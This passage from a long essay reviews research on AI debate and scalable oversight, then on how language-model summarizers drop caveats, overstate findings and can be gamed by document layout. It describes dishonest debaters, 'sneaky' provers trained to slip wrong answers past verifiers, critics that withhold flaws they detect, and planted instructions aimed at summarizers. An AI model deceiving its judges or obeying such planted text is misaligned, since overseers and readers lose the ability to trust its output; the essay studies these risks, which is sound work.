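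Suppose the prover makes the 100 claims about the number. The estimator knows that one of them is false, so it gives each a 99 percent chance of being true. The prover picks one and bets that 99 percent is too low. If the claim is true, the prover gains 0.01 points, and if it is false, the prover loses 0.99. The claim is true 99 times out of 100, so the prover's average gain is zero. Betting that 99 percent is too high also gives an average of zero, so the prover gains nothing from the lie on average, even though the estimator doesn't know which claim is false.

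Under the same rules, an honest prover gains little from an argument that depends on every step. Suppose all 100 claims are true, but a dishonest estimator says that the conclusion is false and that any one of the claims could be the reason. The estimator can then give each claim a 99 percent probability of being true without contradicting itself. The honest prover bets that one of these probabilities is too low and gains 0.01, hardly more than a dishonest prover would.

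Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that honest arguments are stable. An argument has stability ρ if, when each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. If the conclusion needs all 100 claims, ρ is 100, because a 1 percent doubt about each can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. Suppose instead that the conclusion is that most of 90 studies support a drug, and 60 of them do. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to overturn it, so complete doubt about the conclusion would require an average chance of error of 25 percent in each, and ρ is 4.

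An honest prover with a stable argument is guaranteed a positive average reward if it can answer every smaller claim correctly. A dishonest prover gets almost no reward on average, even if its argument is unstable. Instability therefore makes the method reject some true answers rather than accept false ones, which reduces its usefulness but not its safety.

The guarantee has other limits. The size of the estimator in the proof grows with 2³*^q^*, where *q* is the number of smaller claims per round. This factor is 64 for two claims but about a billion for ten, so the prover would have to spread its 100 claims over several rounds. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists, because the procedure it uses to construct one needs the true answers. And the two systems must have similar abilities, since a much stronger prover could exploit information that the estimator lacks. The 2026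 version of the paper corrects the main theorem of an earlier draft, which had defined stability wrongly.

### How much the 2025 result changes

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the method for other researchers, and Barnes replied in the comments. She admired the technical work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original report and that it rules out any argument in which errors can add up, such as a proof that needs every step. Her report had asked how to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and she had never doubted that a judge could stay safe by rejecting both.

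Irving agreed with her and added that most later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, suggested that the result could still significantly change the views of people who hadn't realised that obfuscation threatens only the acceptance of true answers.

The method's usefulness depends on how many important truths have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that enough independent evidence always produces a stable argument. But it can be hard to tell whether evidence is independent, since three studies may all rely on the same faulty data. For mathematics, where every step matters, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the AI systems could write proofs for a computer to check, and debate only the less precise claims.

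In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with the method on questions about long passages, using a stronger language model in place of the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 percent, the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and the prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou conclude that models may not learn honesty in practice from rules that reward it in theory. The trained models were small, with one to eight billion parameters, and the study didn't test whether the method stops obfuscation. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also argues that work on scalable oversight should centre on learning.

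### The best possible odds of catching a lie

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of argument. The first system breaks its claim into smaller ones and states which are true. The second can object that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, and if it is right, the first system loses at once. Otherwise the second system picks one of the smaller claims at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that claim.

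The table shows how often one random check catches a lie, assuming the liar makes as few false claims as possible. The last column gives the number of separate debates the judge would need for a 95 percent chance of catching the lie at least once.

| The conclusion is true if | The first system says | Fewest false claims in a lie | Chance of catching it | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps are correct | All 100 are | 1 of 100 | 1% | 299 |
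| Most of 99 papers support it | 50 do | 1 of 50 | 2% | 149 |
| At least 90 of 100 tests pass | All 100 do | 11 of 100 | 11% | 26 |
| Most of 90 studies support it | 60 do | 15 of 60 | 25% | 11 |

The protocol would normally reject the first two arguments as too sensitive. The last stays practical even if the debate has two levels. If each study's verdict depends in the same way on 90 pieces of evidence, one debate has at least a 1 in 16 chance of catching a lie, and 47 debates are enough to reach 95 percent. Checking everything would require reviewing 8,100 pieces of evidence.

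This improves on the 2025 method, which guarantees only that lying brings no advantage on average across many questions. Here the odds hold for each question, and honesty is each system's best strategy whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it uses people only to answer questions. If a conclusion depends on all 100 steps of an argument and each step is a separate question, a judge who wants to be right 95 percent of the time has to settle at least 90 of them. This holds even if the judge can see the whole argument and has help from an honest assistant. A better protocol would need some other kind of access to human judgment. With a computer program, a verifier can use the code itself, but the researchers doubt that anything similar would work with human judgment.

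Using one system instead of two doesn't remove the need for robust arguments either. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes a way for one system to prove its answer to the judge. According to Li and colleagues, this works if the answer would survive errors in a small share of the human judgments, or if those judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern.

### Training models to write checkable answers

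Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easy to check. In a prover-verifier game, one model writes solutions and a weaker model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) groups these games with debate because both use competition to bring out information that a weaker judge might otherwise miss.

Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues tested such a game on school mathematics problems in *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained the writing model in two roles, rewarding it in the helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process. Wen and colleagues did not retrain their reward models in this way on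 increasingly convincing mistakes.

As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to check. The method needs questions with known answers, so the result doesn't show that a model's solutions would stay easy to check on questions nobody can grade.

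Another approach is to train a model to write critiques that point a reviewer to possible mistakes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers contain a mistake, and a critic model flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the others. It flags 240 answers, 160 of which contain a mistake. A reviewer with time to check 240 answers would find about 48 mistakes by choosing at random, and up to 160 by checking the flagged answers.

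William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that critiques from language models helped people notice more flaws in summaries. Later researchers have also used critiques in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares ways for a weaker judge to score a stronger model's answers, and concludes that hearing from a critic helps. It cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill. Every method in the study did worse as the supervised system became stronger.

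A critic rewarded only for finding mistakes has a reason to invent them. Li and colleagues describe how Zhihong Shao and colleagues trained a mathematics model in 2025 with one model criticising a proof and another criticising the critique. The second critic can expose an invented mistake because the first has to name a step that somebody can check. But Saunders and colleagues found that even large models may have knowledge about an answer's flaws that they don't put into a critique. A critic that can tell an answer is wrong but can't say where is in the same position as the honest debater with the 1,000-digit number.

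## Language-model summarizers between the document and its reader

A language model can help a tenant or an investor by summarizing a document they would never read in full, much as a critic model helps a code reviewer by pointing out which lines to check. Suppose the buyer of the 100-clause insurance policy gives it to a summarizer that reports a flood exclusion nine times out of ten when there is one and never reports one that isn't there. If half of all policies contain the exclusion, the summary gives her 0.76 bits of usable information about it, as much as reading 90 of the clauses would. If the summarizer works equally well on longer documents, the insurer gains nothing by padding the policy to 1,000 clauses.

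Investors already use models this way. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) describes tools that compare a company's filings across years and show what changed. Such a tool would probably have turned up Baxter's new warning. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) found that after the data company FactSet launched an AI platform in 2023, analysts who adopted it drew on 40 percent more distinct sources in their reports.

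Less experienced investors may benefit too. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (2025) reports a field experiment in which researchers gave investors an AI-generated summary of the annual report during companies' virtual conference calls. These companies received 46 percent more questions than companies without a summary, and the questions were more likely to come from less experienced investors.

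Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) tested summaries more directly in *Bloated Disclosures*, but they withdrew the paper in October 2025 after a co-author couldn't replicate key results, so it no longer counts as evidence. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo summarize about a fifth of the managers' discussions and earnings calls from 2009 to 2020. The summaries were about 25 percent as long as the discussions and 30 percent as long as the calls. By a count of positive and negative words, the tone of the summaries reportedly explained share price movements around the disclosure better than the tone of the originals. The researchers also measured padding, which they called bloat, as the share of a document's length that disappears in the summary. A 20,000-word discussion that shrinks to 5,000 words has a bloat of 75 percent. Companies with losses reportedly had more bloat, as Li's work on hard-to-read reports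 would suggest.

The bloat measure counts everything the model cut as padding, so it can't distinguish a good summary from one that left out something important, and replication wouldn't fix this.

### Caveats that disappear

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tested what GPT-5.4 mini leaves out of its summaries. They used 300 management discussion sections from quarterly reports and 297 earnings calls, all from large American companies in fiscal 2025. The model cut each text to between 4 and 5 percent of its length. Two other models then read either the full text or the summary and judged whether it was good, bad or neutral news for investors.

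A model sometimes changes its judgment when it reads the same text twice, so Lee and colleagues measured that first. The table shows how often the judgment differed from the one based on the full text.

| What the judging models read | Managers' discussions | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summaries from two models, merged | 25.6% | 21.7% |
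| A summary written to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The best of several such summaries, after a check against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

To find out why, the researchers split the documents into single facts. "Revenue rose 12 percent" is a headline fact, and "most of the rise came from a contract that ends in March" gives it context. Context made up 25 percent of the managers' discussions but only 9 percent of the ordinary summaries. When the researchers added the missing context to summaries that had changed the judgment, 37 percent of the judgments changed back. When they added the same number of random or boilerplate facts instead, only 16 to 19 percent changed back.

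The judges were models, and their judgments from the full text could have been wrong. Still, the study shows how a summary can be accurate in every line and leave its reader with a different view from the one the document supports. A company that puts bad news in a caveat benefits when the summary omits it, even though the summarizer has no motive to hide anything. Asking for caveats helps and costs little. Checking several summaries against the source costs between a third more and twice as much as an ordinary summary, and one judgment in five still differs from the one reached from the full text.

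Other tests also found that models leave information out more often than they make it up. One is *Gavel* (2026), which compared models' summaries of 100 long court cases with checklists of the key information. GPT-5 often wrote more than 900 words, even for the shorter cases. Its summaries were much longer than those written by people, so they save the reader less reading.

The problem appears milder with privacy policies, perhaps because the users could ask follow-up questions. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) found that, of 368 answers from a chatbot that explained such policies, 12 left out relevant information unless the user explicitly asked for it, and another 12 repeated the policy's reassuring language. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025), which seems to cover the same chats, gives an example. A user asked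 where their data would go, and the chatbot replied that TikTok mainly shared it internally and with "trusted partners".

A model that fills gaps well can also miss an unusual clause. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), researchers hid one clause of each contract and asked models who should win a dispute about it. The models were right 82 percent of the time when they could see the rest of the contract. Without it, their answers seemed to reflect what contracts generally say, which works when a deal follows industry norms. The study didn't test summaries, but it suggests a risk for them. A summarizer that relies on the norm would get wrong a clause that renews a lease for a full year, which matters to the tenant because it is unusual.

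Software can also check summaries for omissions. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system for hospital records that scores each sentence on how likely a clinician would be to include it in a summary and on whether the model's summary covers it. It then shows the clinician the sentences that a clinician would probably include but the summary lacks. The system learns what is important from clinicians' past summaries, so it may miss a fact that is important only in an unusual case.

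### Claims that grow stronger

A summary can also state a finding more firmly than the source does. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarized. They checked whether the summaries dropped numbers ("75 percent of participants improved" becomes "patients improve"), moved results from the past tense to the present, or turned findings into recommendations.

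Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad claim of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When ChatGPT-4o was prompted to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. The models' summaries of full articles had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad claim as summaries that experts had written for doctors. If 20 percent of the experts' summaries had one, for example, about 55 percent of the models' would. The Claude models overgeneralized least, and several newer models did worse than older ones. Setting a model to give less random answers cut the odds of a broad claim by 76 percent.

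Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects to the standards used to judge the summaries. An abstract is among the most compressed and cautious parts of a paper, Grawitch argues, so almost any rewording counts as an error, and the experts' summaries set a different standard because they were written for clinicians. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified, so their percentages measure departures from the text, not false statements. The models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the percentages shouldn't be read as error rates for current models.

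According to *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025), language models sometimes turn "might" into "will" and omit exceptions, which makes a company's data practices look more sweeping than its privacy policy says. Models can also mislead in the company's favour. If a policy refers to a privacy law, the model may repeat the reference, and the user may conclude that the company complies with it.

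### Facts in the middle of a long text

Longer documents are harder for models to summarize, so length can still help hide facts from readers who rely on summaries. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human-written summaries of scientific papers scored higher for informativeness than model-written ones, and the gap was three times as large for the longest third of the papers as for the shortest. The gap in faithfulness to the source roughly doubled. A likely reason is that models tend to miss material in the middle of a long text, but the comparison doesn't show where the missing facts were.

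*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that when models summarize several news articles together, the summary leans towards the article they read first.

Suppose half of policies exclude floods, and the insurance buyer's summarizer reports the exclusion 90 percent of the time when it is near the front of the policy but only 50 percent of the time when it is in the middle. If the summary doesn't mention floods, the chance that the policy excludes them is 9 percent in the first case and 33 percent in the second. The buyer can't tell from the summary which case she is in, so an insurer that knows about the weakness can exploit it by moving the exclusion to the middle.

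### Companies that write for machines

Companies were adapting their filings to software before language models could summarize them. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), automated downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (2023), Cao, Jiang and colleagues used such downloads to estimate how much of a company's audience was software.

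In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published lists of words that signal good or bad news in financial documents, which anyone could use to score a filing automatically. Companies whose filings were often read by machines then reduced the negative tone measured this way. If "impairment" is on the negative list and "revaluation" isn't, a company can describe the same loss and get a better score. Voice-analysis software also rated these companies' executives as more positive and excited. Cao and colleagues found that the shift in tone was stronger at companies with more to gain, such as those that needed outside finance, and at companies with less risk of a lawsuit.

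Moving a passage may affect a language model more than replacing a word, since a model can often recognize a loss under another name. Bradford Levy, who teaches at the University of Chicago, told Bloomberg Government about a class in which students try to make a filing look better to AI models. They can't rewrite the content, but they can move paragraphs and sections around, and some models are more likely to miss what ends up in the middle. Other students then try to undo the bias. The Bloomberg Government article says that some companies already draft filings so that models will miss or play down unwelcome facts, but it doesn't name any.

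A company can benefit from a summarizer's omissions without knowing why they happen. The insurer with the renewal letters could use a summarizer to test hundreds of wordings in an afternoon instead of two a year, all of them truthful, and keep the one whose summaries mention the price increase least often. An author can also plant instructions to the summarizer in a document, but that is an attack on the tool rather than truthful concealment.

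Companies also use models to write the filings. Esade's *When AI writes risk* warns investors that a shorter, smoother risk section may disclose less, and suggests asking whether the company's risks changed more than the text did.

### Shopping assistants and the sellers they face

Unlike a summarizer, an AI shopping assistant can act on what it reads. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car rental market in which language models played the renters, their assistants and six sellers. The sellers charged about $70 a day for cars that cost them $80 and made up the difference with two charges deep in a twenty-clause agreement. One was a refuelling charge, which renters could avoid only by filling the tank themselves. The other was for a pre-ticked add-on, which an assistant could cancel online.

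The simulated renters read the terms on 83 percent of days, far more often than real people do, yet they cancelled the add-on in time on only 36 percent of rentals. With an assistant that gave advice and reminders, they cancelled in time on 93 percent, and on 97 percent when the assistant could also cancel for them. Reading the terms was therefore not enough for these renters, although real customers who never open the agreement may need the information more than they did.

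Assistants saved their users $13.70 a day while sellers' terms stayed fixed. Once sellers could respond, they raised the daily rate and cut the fees, and the saving fell to $8.70 a day. More than 40 percent of that remaining saving came from assistants making sure the renter got a car at all. Where a seller accepted cancellations only by phone, assistants succeeded at most 13 percent of the time.

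In Gabaix and Laibson's hotel model, the remaining myopic guests pay more when others learn to avoid the extras. Using a simpler simulation without language models, Huang and Xiao likewise forecast that renters without an assistant would pay $3.60 more a day. In the full simulation they paid about $0.40 more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, partly because a seller who drops a fee drops it for everyone. The result depended on how the simulated sellers set their fees, so real markets could differ in either direction.

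A more accurate assistant isn't always better for buyers once sellers respond. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, simulated two sellers who disclosed all their subscription terms but could present the same fees in three ways, one of which required the buyer to convert annual amounts. An AI buyer with a calculator chose the best offer 84 percent of the time, while one given verified totals did so 69 percent of the time. Ning then worked out which prices and presentations the sellers could settle on with each AI buyer. In the outcome worst for consumers, they gained 53 units with verified totals and 33 with the calculator.

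This is because sellers care which offers a buyer misreads. An assistant that misreads only annual prices would score 90 percent on a test where one offer in ten quotes an annual price, but in a market the expensive sellers would all switch to annual prices. Ning's comparison is uncertain, though, because the difference could be in either direction when he recalculated the sellers' choices on resampled data.

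Sellers can also influence an assistant without changing the price. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) treats a marketing cue in a product listing as a hidden discount, equal to the price cut that would make the assistant just as likely to choose the product. Being listed first also acts as a discount, but the platform controls it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes how a seller could exploit such patterns truthfully. A model looks at which of eight products an AI buyer prefers, then rewrites one product's description to appeal to that buyer, under instructions not to invent features.

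Assistants have one advantage over people in that they can follow a strict rule about missing information. As *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out, an American ticket seller can comply with the all-in price rule while saying only that it adds tax at checkout, so an assistant can't tell whether the total fits its user's budget. But the user can tell the assistant to stop whenever it can't work out a maximum total. If enough assistants did this, a seller who left out part of the price would lose sales, much like the beekeeper who doesn't show a certificate.

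### Whose summarizer it is

That rule works only if the assistant serves the buyer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) warns that companies have strong incentives to steer shoppers towards products with higher margins, and that they can use people's trust in a conversational assistant to do it. A retailer's own assistant could describe every product accurately and still mention the cheapest one last.

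The choice of summarizer matters even when nobody designed it to favour one side. Lee and colleagues found that some models' summaries pushed judgments towards good news and others towards bad news, often for the same companies. A company that publishes an AI summary of its own report could run five models and post the most flattering result without editing a word. That summary would also influence what investors ask about, since in the field experiment on conference calls their questions followed the topics in the summary more closely.

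Some tools attach citations to their answers, so a reader can check a claim in a few seconds. Citations can expose invented or overstated claims but not omissions, because an omitted fact has no citation. To find out what a summary of a typical 10-K has left out, an investor would have to read more than 20,000 words, which takes well over an hour. Using a second summarizer is quicker, but the merged summaries in Lee and colleagues' study show that it helps only in part, since two models can leave out the same caveat.

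### Whether a fact that a machine could find has been disclosed

Wesley Gray, who runs an asset management firm, told Bloomberg Government that companies could once bury information deep in a document, "but now everyone has a supercomputer". On this view, courts and regulators should worry less about length. Levy says AI makes the Securities and Exchange Commission's push for shorter filings increasingly irrelevant, and that the SEC should instead study how managers try to influence AI readers. Andrew Behar, who runs a shareholder advocacy group, thinks the SEC is suppressing information just as investors become able to handle more of it. The SEC's chief economist, Joshua White, replies that companies also have to spend money producing and verifying disclosures.

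Retail investors in Hong Kong rarely use generative AI to summarize filings, according to CUHK Business School, so Gray's "everyone" is too broad. Some don't know what it can do or how to prompt it, and others may doubt its accuracy.

The buried-facts rulings that Greco traced predate summarizers, but their reasoning also applies to them. Courts ask what a reasonable shareholder would notice, and in criminal cases they have given weight to whether a file is searchable. If most shareholders used summarizers, a judge might reasonably be less strict about how a company lays out its pages. But if any fact a machine could find counted as disclosed, companies would benefit from placing bad news where machines usually miss it, and shareholders without a summarizer would be worse off.

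A judge could instead ask an expert to give the proxy statement to several widely used summarizers, with a neutral request such as "What should I know before I vote?", and count how often the fact appears. A fact that appears in nine out of ten summaries is easy to find for anyone with such a tool, but one that appears only when somebody asks about it by name is still hidden from a shareholder who doesn't know to ask.
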